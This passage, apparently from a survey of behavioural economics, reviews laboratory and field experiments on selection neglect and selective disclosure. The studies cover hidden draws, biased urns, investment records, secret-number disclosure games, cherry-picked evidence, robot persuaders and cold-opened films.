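Enke assigned each subject the degree of naivety that fitted the largest number of her eight answers. This analysis covers 224 people, including those who worked on one average at a time and a group that received feedback, which didn't reduce the neglect. For 60 per cent of them, the best fit was exactly 0 or 1. Enke counted a type as stable if it fitted at least three of the eight answers, which was true of 53 per cent of subjects. Of these, 87 per cent were exactly 0 or 1. An average of one half therefore describes few individuals, and a mixture like this loses more than a group in which every reader is half naive.

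Three answers out of eight is a lenient criterion, and the clear split covers slightly less than half of all subjects. The others answered inconsistently, but their average degree of naivety was still 0.35, so their answers were not scattered randomly around the correct one. Subjects with better school grades showed less neglect. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the neglect, because subjects with selected draws spent about as long on each task as the control group.

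The classification can also mistake a naive reader for a visible-only one. In three of the eight tasks, the visible draws average exactly 100, so both types of reader give the same answer. A perfectly naive subject would score 1 in those three tasks and get no other score more than twice, so Enke's method would record her as a stable visible-only reader. Separating the two types requires a different treatment.

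### Hiding draws at random

In that treatment, the computer draws eight numbers and shows four chosen at random. The hidden draws are now worth 100 each on average, so there is no selection to neglect. If the four visible draws average 120, sophisticated and naive readers both answer 110, while a visible-only reader still answers 120.

If many of the neglectful subjects in the main treatment had been naive, they would have answered correctly here and the neglectful group would have shrunk. Instead, the answers of the 75 subjects again split into two groups, and Enke found no statistically significant difference between this distribution of types and the one under selective hiding. With samples of this size, he could have missed a modest share of naive readers, but the result still suggests that most of the neglectful subjects left the hidden draws out altogether.

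Most subjects could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke paid them to say what draws above 100, or below it, would average, almost 80 per cent answered correctly. The difficulty seems to come earlier, when the reader decides what the problem is. In Enke's interpretation, the hidden draws often do not come to mind, and the reader treats the average of the draws she sees as the average of all of them.

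### Harder arithmetic

If forgetting is the problem, anything that keeps the reader busy should make it worse. Enke tested this with a pool in which half of the numbers are 70 and the other half average 130. A subject who guesses "above" then knows that every hidden draw is exactly 70. Three groups of 75 faced different amounts of arithmetic:

- In the hard version, the high numbers were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. A subject might see 150, 104, 148 and 114.
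- In the easy version, every high number was 130, so she would see 130 four times.
- In the short version, the numbers were those of the hard version, but the computer made only two draws. She might see just 150.

The average degree of naivety was 0.13 in the easy version and 0.22 in the short one, and the median was zero in both. The average was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the hard version, although subjects spent longer on each task. A one-line reminder about the hidden draws also reduced neglect in the original design, which fits the same explanation.

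The easier versions may have worked partly by making the missing information more visible, and not only by reducing mental effort. When a pool contains only two values and the screen shows one of them four times, the missing 70s are conspicuous. When a subject knows there were two draws and sees only one, the missing draw is obvious. Either way, the degree of naivety depends on the display, so a designer cannot measure it once and reuse the result.

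### What a visible-only reader needs

In Guo and Spiess's highlighting model, a naive reader remembers every hidden feature and assumes it has an ordinary value. Many of Enke's subjects don't seem to do this, and a display that suits a naive reader can badly mislead them.

In the earlier case file, each of the 100 yes/no features has a 0.3 probability of being yes, and a reader wants to know how many are yes. The algorithm can show her ten of them. If the true number is 36, the best display for a naive reader has nine yeses and one no, because she adds the 27 yeses she expects among the 90 features she can't see. A visible-only reader who sees the same display concludes that 90 of the 100 features are yes, because nine of the ten shown are.

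| Display | Naive guess | Visible-only guess | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine yeses, one no | 36 | 90 | 36 |
| Four yeses, six noes | 31 | 40 | 36 |

The second display is a miniature of the file, with roughly the same share of yeses as the whole. It leaves a naive reader with an error of 5, while the first display leaves a visible-only reader with an error of 54. Under squared loss, the miniature does better for a crowd of these two types if more than one reader in 117 is visible-only. But if the algorithm always matches the proportion in this way, sophisticated readers learn the total only to within about five, whereas in this case the first display would tell them the exact number.

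A naive reader benefits from seeing surprising items, because she already assumes that the rest are ordinary. A visible-only reader who sees only surprises concludes that everything is surprising, so she needs a representative selection. Sometimes no selection helps her, as in the example of the friend with two dice. She doubles whichever number he names, so her error is always the difference between the dice and her loss stays at 5.83.

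This also weakens the worst-case argument for designing for naive readers, because that argument compared them only with sophisticated readers. If some readers are visible-only, the worst case may occur with them.

The control group suggests another approach, which is to show stand-ins for the hidden information. With these on the screen, the median answers were almost exactly right in all eight tasks. But the stand-ins took up as much room as the draws they replaced, and someone had to work out their values from the selection rule.

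Enke's draws are also all of one kind, so it is natural to average them, whereas a house's roof and its number of bedrooms have no meaningful average. His experiment does not show whether a buyer who sees three features of a house forgets the other forty or assumes they are ordinary.

### Knowing the rule and not knowing it

Selection neglect can disappear when the selection rule is simple enough. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each subject a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls with replacement. It showed the subject every red ball it drew but, on average, only one in ten of the blue balls. The subject then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red, and earned €10 if her guess in a randomly chosen round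 was right.

The rule distorts the sample heavily. In the long run, red balls make up 53 per cent of the visible balls from the urn with 10 red ones, 87 per cent from the urn with 40 and 94 per cent from the urn with 60. A reader who treated the visible balls as a random sample would guess 60 red balls most of the time, whichever urn she had.

Three groups of 62 students received different explanations. One learned the full rule, another learned only that some of the five draws would be missing, and the third learned nothing about missing draws.

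| What subjects knew | Guesses of 60 | Average guess | Subjects who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 31.3% | 38.2 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were missing | 53.1% | 46.0 | 46.8% |
| Nothing about missing draws | 56.6% | 48.0 | 38.7% |

Without neglect, about a third of guesses should be 60 and the average should be near 36.7. The group that knew the rule came close to both. Only 57 per cent of their guesses matched the best answer, so not all of them were reasoning correctly, but their errors were not biased towards red.

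Enke's subjects also knew the rule, and many still neglected the hidden draws. One likely reason for the difference is that the urn problem is easier. Every missing ball is blue, so a subject who sees two red balls out of five draws can be certain that the other three were blue. This resembles the easy version of Enke's task, where the median subject showed no neglect either. The urn experiment is also a less sensitive test, because a subject who chooses among three answers can neglect selection slightly without changing her guess.

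Mistakes are harder to define in the other two groups, because a reader who doesn't know the rule can have good reasons for treating the sample as random. López-Pérez and colleagues present this as compatible with Bayesian reasoning from unusual starting beliefs. The more reflective subjects in these groups took the sample at face value more consistently, so they were more likely to overestimate how many of the balls were red.

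The subjects who did not know the rule knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red, yet most of them saw samples that were far redder than that. As these samples grew, random sampling became a less plausible explanation, but the subjects became more confident in their guesses. By the end they were about as confident as the group that knew the rule. Telling them that some draws were missing did not change their confidence. The experimenters did not pay for accurate confidence reports, so the levels may be unreliable, but this does not obviously explain why confidence rose.

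### Learning from what other people chose

Outside the laboratory, records often lack outcomes for options that nobody tried. An investor can look up how funded projects turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, built an investment game around this problem. A project is a roll of three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 in the later rounds and a success pays €3.40, so investing is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 29 per cent.

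The investor sees one of the dice. If it shows s, the chance of success is (s² − s)/200, which is 28 per cent for an 8 and 36 per cent for a 9. A risk-neutral investor should therefore invest only if the die shows a 9 or a 10. Subjects knew how the dice worked, but they also received a record of past projects in which other people had invested after seeing a different die.

If her die shows a 6, the true chance of success is 15 per cent. But if the others invest whenever their die shows at least 6, every project in the record has a second die of 6 or more, and 30 per cent of those with a 6 on her die succeeded. An investor who trusts the record will invest on a 6. She will end up investing on half of all possible values instead of a fifth.

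The laboratory experiment had 192 subjects, with 48 in each of four versions. The table gives the share of die values on which they invested in the last five rounds:

| What the record contains | Correct | Predicted if they trust the record | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Projects that two others invested in | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others is an all-knowing computer | 20% | 58% | 42% |
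| Projects that others chose after seeing the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Subjects invested too much even with a complete record, perhaps because they enjoyed investing. The evidence for neglect is the increase from 28 to 36 per cent when the record became selective, which is much smaller than full trust in the record would produce. The all-knowing computer invested only in projects that would succeed, which made the record look even better, and the people who learned from that record made worse decisions.

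Selection does no harm in the last row, because the others chose by looking at the same die that the reader sees. When she compares projects with the same value on that die, she learns nothing more about the other two dice from the choice. Naive and sophisticated readers agree under this condition.

In a second, online experiment with 1,000 people, Barron and colleagues tried to separate participants' beliefs from their taste for investing. Each participant played the investment game once and also made choices in two sets of lotteries, one with the correct chances of success and one with the chances suggested by the record. Of the 202 participants in the main version, 47 per cent invested exactly as they did in the lotteries based on the record, and only 3 per cent exactly as they did in the correct ones. Another 25 per cent invested even more than the record would justify.

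The average degree of naivety, where 1 means investing as the record suggests, fell from 1.09 with three dice to 0.73 with two. Leading questions and an extra table showing how many projects past investors had invested in made no clear difference.

Poor arithmetic may explain some of this. Working out the chances for three dice is hard, and participants who saw no record also invested too much. Barron and colleagues therefore lowered the total needed for success from 22 to 17. In that version, people without a record came closer to investing correctly, but 48 per cent of those with a record still followed it exactly.

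A reader who knew the chances for the dice and merely overlooked the selection would have no use for the record, because she could learn nothing new from it. People who follow the record let the visible sample replace what they know about the whole, and in that respect they resemble Enke's visible-only readers more than the naive reader of the highlighting model. For someone who cannot work out the chances, it is reasonable to start from the record but a mistake to give it full weight.

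### When the reader's own choices shape the sample

A reader's own decisions can also determine what she sees. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had 134 subjects vote alongside two computers for 100 rounds. The majority chose between a safe payment and a risky project, which was good a quarter of the time. Subjects learned whether the project was good only if the majority chose it. They didn't know how often it was good or how often the computers erred, so this experiment tests whether people can discover selection from experience.

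For 66 subjects, the computers always voted for a good project and each voted for a bad one a third of the time. Good projects therefore always went ahead, while subjects never saw many of the bad ones. A subject's own caution increased this bias. If she never voted for the project, 75 per cent of those she saw would be good, compared with 37.5 per cent if she always voted for it. Even the lower figure is well above the true share of good projects.

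After 100 rounds, these subjects put the chance of a good project at 48.4 per cent on average. The true rate in their rounds was 25.6 per cent and the rate among the projects they saw was 56.1 per cent, so the degree of naivety in their average belief was about 0.75. The other 68 subjects faced computers that voted at random, so their sample was unbiased. Their average estimate was 30.6 per cent.

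Subjects could have found the correct strategy without knowing anything about the computers. A subject's vote decided the outcome only when the computers disagreed, and they disagreed only about bad projects. Anyone who looked back at only those rounds would have seen that the project was bad every time and stopped voting for it. Only three subjects explained this correctly in writing at the end. On average, subjects estimated that the project was good 44.6 per cent of the time when their vote decided the outcome, but the correct figure was zero.

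Subjects did give extra weight to the rounds they had decided. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median subject counted these rounds between four and five times as heavily as the others. This reduced the error only slightly, because a subject decided only about one round in three. Low stakes are unlikely to fully explain the error. A fully naive strategy earned about 94 per cent as much as the best one, but the group with random computers faced similar stakes and learned to be more cautious.

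Experience with investments does not seem to remove the problem either. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) reports that companies mostly advertise their best-performing funds, with a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentile. In one experiment, novice investors and financial professionals both responded to such figures as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another, a simple cue about the range of funds from which the advertised ones were chosen corrected the error for a large, well-known company. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people tend to ignore the wider set from which the examples come, rather than misunderstand selection itself, which agrees with Enke's explanation.

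Fund advertisements are a less clean test than draws from a computer, because an investor's beliefs about funds also affect her choice. In *Fooled by Success* (2021), Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen report seven experiments on fund advertisements and attribute the appeal of past returns to a belief that winning streaks continue. An investor with that belief would prefer funds with high past returns even if the company listed every fund it runs.

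## Experiments in which people choose what to disclose

When a computer selects the information, the experimenter can tell the reader the rule, but a person with a stake in the reader's guess chooses his own. The reader has to infer his rule from his interests, and he has to predict how she will interpret what he shows her. If he can prove what he knows at no cost, unraveling should make both tasks easy, because only people with the least favorable information would stay silent.

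### A secret number from 1 to 5

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this prediction with 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired subjects at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it or skipped the report. He could not lie or be vague. The reader then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Their payoffs in points were:

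- reader: 110 − 20 × |guess − secret number|¹·⁴
- sender: 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)¹·⁴

A reader earns 110 points for a correct guess, 90 if she is off by 1 and 57 if she is off by 2, and she loses 29 if she is off by 4. The sender's payoff depends only on the reader's guess and ranges from −29 when she guesses 1 to 110 when she guesses 5.

The table covers the 234 subjects who got no feedback on the results between rounds. Some of them kept one role throughout, while the rest switched between roles at random. The other subjects got feedback after every round, and their guesses improved.

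| | Fixed roles | Changing roles |
|---|---|---|
| Senders reported a 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reported a 2 | 42% | 43% |
| Senders reported a 3 | 82% | 78% |
| Senders reported a 4 | 94% | 93% |
| Senders reported a 5 | 97% | 93% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 |

Information unraveled mostly but not completely. Senders nearly always reported high numbers, but they hid more than half of their 2s, although the theory predicts that they would report all of them. When senders reported nothing, readers' guesses were about half a point too high on average. A naive reader would guess 3, the average of all five numbers, so the average guess corresponds to a degree of naivety of 0.40 in both versions.

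An error of this size is enough to make senders hide 2s. Suppose senders hide only 1s and 2s. When a sender reports nothing, a sophisticated reader guesses 1.5 and a naive one guesses 3, so readers with average naivety χ guess 1.5 + 1.5χ on average. That is more than 2 whenever χ exceeds one third, so a sender who wants a high average guess does better by hiding a 2 than by reporting it.

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 subjects and numbers from 1 to 10. The pattern was the same. After silence, guesses averaged 3.42, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.62. The degree of naivety was lower, at 0.28.

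### Accurate senders and mistaken readers

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked senders what readers had guessed on average when a sender reported nothing. Senders with fixed roles answered 2.27, close to the true figure of 2.24. In more than 85 per cent of decisions, senders reported a number above the guess they expected or hid one below it. Most senders who hid a 2 did so because they correctly expected readers to guess too high, not because they were confused.

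Readers' beliefs were less accurate. Those with fixed roles thought that senders had reported a 2 about 27 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 42 per cent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. They therefore overestimated how often silent senders had a 2 or a 3. A reader who ignored the sender's choice would make a different mistake and think that senders hide a 5 as readily as a 1. The average reader seems to have understood that senders hide low numbers but to have set the cutoff too high, as if following the unraveling argument for a round or two and then stopping. Subjects were not paid for accurate answers to these questions, so the answers are weaker evidence than the guesses.

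In the version with changing roles, the same people hid 2s as senders and overrated silence as readers. The reader's task is probably harder, because a sender knows his number and has to predict one guess, while a reader has to imagine what he would have done with each of five numbers.

Some readers guessed wrongly even when the number was on the screen, so part of the excess in the guesses has nothing to do with silence. After a report of 5, readers with fixed roles guessed 4.7 on average. Jin and colleagues set aside the five of these 57 readers who usually got reported numbers wrong, and estimated that the rest guessed at random 11 per cent of the time. Random guesses average 3. If the five always guessed at random, confusion would raise the average guess after silence by about 0.24, nearly half of the observed excess of 0.51. By the same calculation, confusion explains about a third of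 the excess in the version with changing roles. A degree of naivety of 0.40 therefore probably overstates how badly people allow for silence.

Jin and colleagues also estimated the degree of naivety with a model that allows for confusion and for readers who want to be kind to senders. For readers with fixed roles as a group, they could only place it between 0.04 and 0.59. The range is wide because readers could guess only in half steps, so 2 was the best guess for readers with quite different beliefs. Most individual estimates were close to 0 or 1, similar to the split Enke found when a computer hid the numbers.

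Readers lost money after silence both because they guessed poorly and because they lacked information. Jin and colleagues measured payoffs relative to the worst result a reader could have had with each number. By this measure, readers with fixed roles earned 10.5 per cent less after silence than they could have earned with the most profitable guess, and 22.2 per cent less than if the sender had told them the number. Even a sophisticated reader who made the most profitable guess would therefore have earned about 13 per cent less than with disclosure, so more than half of the readers' loss came from what senders withheld.

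Higher stakes made little difference. At the end of the experiment, 57 subjects made one more guess about a number that an earlier sender had hidden, for ten times the usual reward. Their payoffs fell 9.3 per cent short of the best possible, which is not significantly different from the 10.5 per cent shortfall at the usual stakes.

### Cherry-picking replaces silence

A sender with only one number can conceal it but can't cherry-pick. To allow cherry-picking, Farina and colleagues had 414 students at Columbia and New York University play the urn game from the theory of persuasion. The sender draws N balls and may show the reader up to K of them. An A is the best evidence that the urn is red. The reader then guesses the probability that it is red.

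Six groups played with different values of K and N. The students kept the same role for 30 rounds, and after each round they saw the colour of the urn and every ball the sender had drawn. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when everyone had some experience. In the table, grades run from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or an empty slot.

| Balls shown, at most | Balls drawn | Slots filled | Average grade | Average grade if every sender showed his best |
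|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

When senders had no spare balls to choose from, they left more than a third of the slots empty. Hiding every D and nothing else would have left about a quarter empty, so they must have hidden some better balls too. With ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled almost every slot, and the grades they showed rose sharply. Across the six groups, 24 per cent of senders cherry-picked, showing the best they had, in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56 per cent did so in at least four fifths of them.

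### How far readers adjust

Readers were more sceptical when the sender had drawn more balls. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average when he had drawn one ball and 0.64 when he had drawn fifty. The correct answer is 0.82 for a random draw, but with fifty balls it would be 0.50 if every sender showed his best one.

Some senders did not show their best, so Farina and colleagues calculated how a reader should respond to what senders actually did. Their regression estimates imply that the best guess after an A from a pool of fifty was about 0.55. Readers' guesses were about 0.09 too high.

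The same regressions compare displays with equal average grades. When the sender could show one ball, readers' guesses were 17 points lower, out of 100, with a pool of fifty balls than with a pool of one, and should have been 26 points lower. When he could show three, their guesses were 28 points lower with a pool of fifty than with a pool of three, and should have been 43 points lower. In both cases readers made about two thirds of the necessary adjustment. They came closest when the sender chose three balls from ten, where their guesses fell by 25 points and should have fallen by 31.

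The number of slots also matters. If the sender had ten balls in each case, three balls that average a B are better evidence than one B, because he had to use lower-ranked balls to fill the extra slots. For equal grades, the best guess was 18 points higher with three balls than with one. Readers' guesses were about 8 points higher, although this estimate is imprecise.

### Senders who decline to mislead

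To see why the average grades were lower than predicted, Farina and colleagues calculated how far each sender's displays fell below the best he could have shown, separately for red and yellow urns. They then used a clustering program to sort the senders into three groups by these two figures.

The largest group of senders cherry-picked whatever the colour of the urn. This group made up 58 per cent of senders when they could show three balls from ten, and 71 per cent when they could show three from fifty. A smaller group, 9 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second, showed their best balls when the urn was red but poor ones, often their worst, when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call them deception averse. These senders could not lie in this game, but they could have misled the reader with true evidence and chose not to. The remaining senders fitted neither description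 well.

This minority appeared in all six treatments, even when Farina and colleagues changed the number of groups or the way they summarized behaviour. It is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the clustering program, which always finds groups, even in noise. These senders probably didn't misunderstand the task, because they chose well when the urn was red. When choosing three balls from fifty, they earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for the cherry-pickers.

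Their presence changes what a reader should infer from a good display. Suppose one sender in six refuses to show an A from a yellow urn, and everyone else shows an A whenever he has one. With fifty balls, nearly every sender has one. All the senders with red urns then show an A, as do five sixths of those with yellow urns, so the probability of red given an A is 6/11, or 0.55. A reader who assumed everyone cherry-picks would put it at 0.50, which is slightly too suspicious. She would also learn less than she could from the mix of displays, because she would expect almost every sender to show an A whatever the colour of his urn.

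The next table shows how much information this leaves, measured by the correlation between the colour of the urn and the reader's guess. The prediction assumes that every sender shows his best evidence and that every reader knows this. The second column of figures gives the correlation for a perfect reader facing the actual senders.

| Balls shown and drawn | Prediction | Perfect reader | Actual readers |
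|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With a pool of fifty, senders revealed far more information than the theory predicts. Earlier disclosure experiments could not have found this, because their theory predicted that senders would reveal everything. Readers used only part of the extra information. When they saw three balls from fifty, they did worse than predicted, although a perfect reader would have done much better. General optimism cannot explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every guess doesn't change a correlation. The readers must have responded inconsistently to similar displays or misjudged which displays were better.

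### Misreading silence and misreading a good display

Farina and colleagues could compare how badly readers handle silence and cherry-picking because their game produces both. The table shows how far the average guess was above the best guess, in points out of 100.

| Balls shown and drawn | All displays | Every slot filled | Complete silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 of 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
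| 1 of 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 of 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 3 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 of 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | – |

Readers guessed 10 to 15 points too high after silence and 5 to 12 points too high after a full display from a larger pool. All but one of the differences between these errors are statistically insignificant, and Farina and colleagues conclude that the errors are of similar size. They attribute more total harm to cherry-picking because readers encounter it more often. The sender was silent about a third of the time when one ball was drawn, while nearly every display from a large pool was cherry-picked.

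However, readers' estimates were also 5 points too high when the ball they saw was the only one drawn, so general optimism may explain about half of the error after silence in that treatment. The average error was also no larger with three balls from ten than with three from three, and the increase there appears only when displays with equal grades are compared.

Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of naive and sophisticated readers, in the same proportions in every treatment, could produce the overall pattern. If the sender can only conceal information, naive readers go wrong only when something is missing, but if he has a large pool to choose from, they go wrong almost every time.

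For a single A from a pool of fifty, for example, the average guess was 0.64, about a third of the way from the best guess of 0.55 to the naive guess of 0.82. An analyst who assumed that every sender cherry-picks would take 0.50 as the correct answer and estimate the degree of naivety at 0.44 instead of about 0.33.

### A strength on show and a flaw left out

If readers forget about what they cannot see, a visible gap might remind them. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the game with one secret number from 1 to 5. For the other half, the sender had two independent numbers, like two qualities of a product, and could report both, either or neither. A reader who saw a 5 next to a blank therefore had good reason to ask why the blank was there. Readers made a separate whole-number guess for each secret number,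 and nobody received feedback.

| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders reported a 1 | 6% | 16% |
| Senders reported a 2 | 29% | 51% |
| Senders reported a 3 | 73% | 77% |
| Senders reported a 4 | 92% | 91% |
| Senders reported a 5 | 95% | 93% |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess for a hidden number | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Senders with two numbers reported low ones twice as often, 33 per cent of the time compared with 17. In 37 per cent of rounds they reported only one of the two, and in 87 per cent of those rounds the number they hid was no higher than the one they showed. They were less likely to report a 2 or a 3 when their other number was a 1.

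Farina and Leccese paid senders for accurate predictions of what readers would guess. Senders expected a guess of about 2 when they reported nothing, whether they had one number or two. They expected a guess of 1.75 for a hidden number when they reported the other one. They evidently thought the omission would make readers suspicious.

Readers were no more suspicious with two numbers than with one. Their average guess about a hidden number was higher with two, even when the sender had reported the other number. Measured against the true averages, the degree of naivety rose from 0.38 to 0.63. Each version had only 30 readers, so it is more certain that naivety did not fall than that it rose. Some senders who reported a 2 would therefore have done better to hide it, since readers guessed 2.58 for a hidden number. Readers got more information because senders overestimated how suspicious they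 would be.

In Enke's experiment, neglect was low when the missing draws were conspicuous, but the subjects knew the rule and could work out exactly what the computer had hidden. Seeing a gap is less useful to a reader who must also work out why a person left it. Farina and Leccese contrast their result with an experiment by Sheth (2021), in which a second, competing sender also increased disclosure. Those senders expected readers to deal more often with whoever disclosed, but did not expect them to become more sceptical.

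### Human and robot persuaders

Readers may struggle partly because they have to guess another person's strategy. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) removed this uncertainty for some readers by replacing the human persuader with a robot. Their game simplifies a model by Di Tillio and colleagues in which a researcher picks the site of a medical trial.

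Each of two bins holds 50 balls, which are all red or all blue with equal probability. A project is worth one point for every red ball, so its value is 0, 50 or 100 points. The persuader wants the reader to accept the project and opens one bin. The reader sees the colour of its balls and either accepts the project or keeps a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader knows nothing about the bins in the first 30 rounds, but in the next 30 he secretly learns the colour of one of them. His best strategy, which the robot always follows, is then to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue.

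Without his inside knowledge, the project would be worth 75 points on average after a red bin and 25 after a blue one. With it, the average falls to 66.7 after red, because he looked for red, and to 0 after blue, because he must have known that the first bin was blue and then found that the second was blue too. A naive reader still assumes 75 and 25. Her decision differs from a sophisticated reader's in two situations: when she would give up 10 points and sees blue, and when she would give up 70 and sees red. In both, she accepts and the sophisticated reader declines.

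The 2019 working paper on the experiment reports how often readers accepted in these situations:

| | Human, no inside knowledge | Human, inside knowledge | Robot, no inside knowledge | Robot, inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, blue bin | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |
| 70 points, red bin | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |

The human persuaders followed the best strategy 84 per cent of the time. Once persuaders had inside knowledge, readers accepted about as often from the robot as from people. Readers who faced the robot changed their behaviour more between the two halves of the experiment than those who faced people, which Degan and colleagues take as a sign that uncertainty about a human's strategy plays some role. But much of that difference arose because readers who faced the robot accepted more often in the first half, before anyone could manipulate anything. With 18 readers in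 each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The robot also makes it clearer which choices are mistakes. Human persuaders sometimes departed from the best strategy, so a project was still worth about 12 points on average after a blue bin. A reader who gave up 10 points for it gained slightly on average, but one who assumed perfect manipulation would have wrongly declined it. With the robot, a blue bin proved that the project was worthless, yet readers accepted it 37 per cent of the time, which uncertainty about a person's strategy cannot explain.

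The persuader's inside knowledge nevertheless helped some readers. A reader with 40 points to give up should accept after red and decline after blue in both halves of the experiment. Without inside knowledge, the persuader sometimes opens the blue bin when the other is red, and she turns down a project worth 50. With it, he opens the red bin, and her expected payoff rises from 57.5 to 60 points. In the experiment, the payoff rose from 54.2 to 57.3. Readers with 10 points to give up also gained from the persuader's knowledge, while those with 70 lost, because a project worth 50 is worth less than the points they give up for it.

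Persuaders did better than the theory predicts. If readers are sophisticated, inside knowledge should lower persuaders' payoffs when the reader has 10 or 70 points to give up, but it raised them at 70 points and left them almost unchanged at 10.

### From students to markets

A seller in a market may stay silent because he doesn't know his quality, because disclosure costs money or because he thinks buyers don't care. Laboratory experiments can remove these reasons. In the game of Jin and colleagues, a blank screen could only mean that the sender had chosen not to report the number, yet senders still hid most of their 2s. Misreading alone can therefore stop unraveling before it is complete. Games with secret numbers can't measure how much of the silence in a given market comes from misreading.

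The games also give readers information that they usually lack. Farina and colleagues told everyone the size of the pool so that a wrong belief about it could not explain the errors. A shopper who reads three glowing reviews seldom knows how many the seller had to choose from, and she can misjudge that number too. But she knows that she is looking at an advertisement, which might put her on guard. The experimenters deliberately used neutral words such as "S Player" and "bin", which give no such cue.

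The direction of the errors is more likely to carry over to other settings than their size. In every version of the game with secret numbers, senders hid low numbers and readers overestimated what was hidden. But the degree of naivety varied, from 0.28 with ten possible numbers to about 0.4 with five and 0.63 with two attributes, even though all the experiments took place at American universities and used almost the same payoffs. A designer therefore has little reason to trust any one of these figures for hospital files or house listings.

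It is even harder to generalize from the senders who declined to mislead. With three balls from fifty, they gave up about 14 points per round compared with the cherry-pickers, worth 17 cents. A salesman who depends on commission gives up far more money by showing the same restraint. The students were also anonymous and had a random new partner each round, so they had no reputation to protect, whereas a firm may lose customers if they catch it misleading them.

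Students may do better in these games than the general public would, since Enke's subjects with better school grades showed less neglect. But the games are new to students, while a used-car dealer at an auction has seen many sellers leave out the service history and has later found out what was wrong with the cars.

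## Field data on markets where sellers may stay silent

Buyers in a market have often bought similar things before, and they can lose more from a bad purchase than subjects lose from a mistake in an experiment. If experience or higher stakes eliminate selection neglect, sellers of poor products should gain nothing by staying silent. But most field data show only which sellers disclosed, not what buyers believed about the others. Sellers may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to naive buyers.

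### Four explanations for the same silence

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and sellers disclose it when they know it is above 20. Each row of the table gives a different reason for this cutoff. Buyers are sophisticated unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Reason for the silence | Average quality of silent sellers | Buyers' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing costs a seller as much as 10 points of quality are worth | 10 | 10 |
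| One seller in sixteen doesn't know his own quality | 20 | 20 |
| One buyer in four is naive | 10 | 20 |
| One buyer in four is unaware that sellers can disclose | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, a seller of quality 20 can raise buyers' guess from 10 to 20 by disclosing, which just covers his cost. In the second, some of the silent sellers are of ordinary quality, so silence is weaker evidence of low quality. In the last two, a quarter of buyers guess 50 and the rest guess 10. The average guess is already 20, so a seller of quality 20 again has nothing to gain by disclosing.

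The cutoff is always 20, so data on who discloses cannot separate these explanations. The gap between the last two columns is more useful. Sophisticated buyers are right on average about silent sellers, whatever the reason for the silence. An economist who knows how good the silent sellers were can compare their sales with those of equally good sellers who disclosed. If the silent sellers did better on average, buyers overrated them. The comparison has to cover all the silent sellers, because even when no buyer makes a mistake, as in the first row, a seller of quality 5 gains from silence and one of quality 15 loses.

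A law that forces every seller to disclose provides a second test. In the first row, the law would lower buyers' guesses about the worst of the previously silent sellers and raise their guesses about the best. In the last two rows, it would lower buyers' average guess about every previously silent seller.

Neither test separates naive buyers from unaware ones. A researcher could do that by asking buyers what they know, or by announcing that the information exists and seeing whether buyers start to treat silence as a bad sign.

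With energy certificates for homes, the explanations can overlap. An owner who has never had an assessment doesn't know the home's rating and may have to pay to find out, so the first two rows could both apply. Owners who have a certificate but leave the rating out of their advertisement would provide a cleaner test, if the researcher could see both the rating and the sale price.

### Films that studios kept from critics

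Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they refuse, a practice called cold opening. Critics review these films after they open, typically by the Monday, so researchers can still find out how good they were. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10 to 30 per cent more US box-office revenue.

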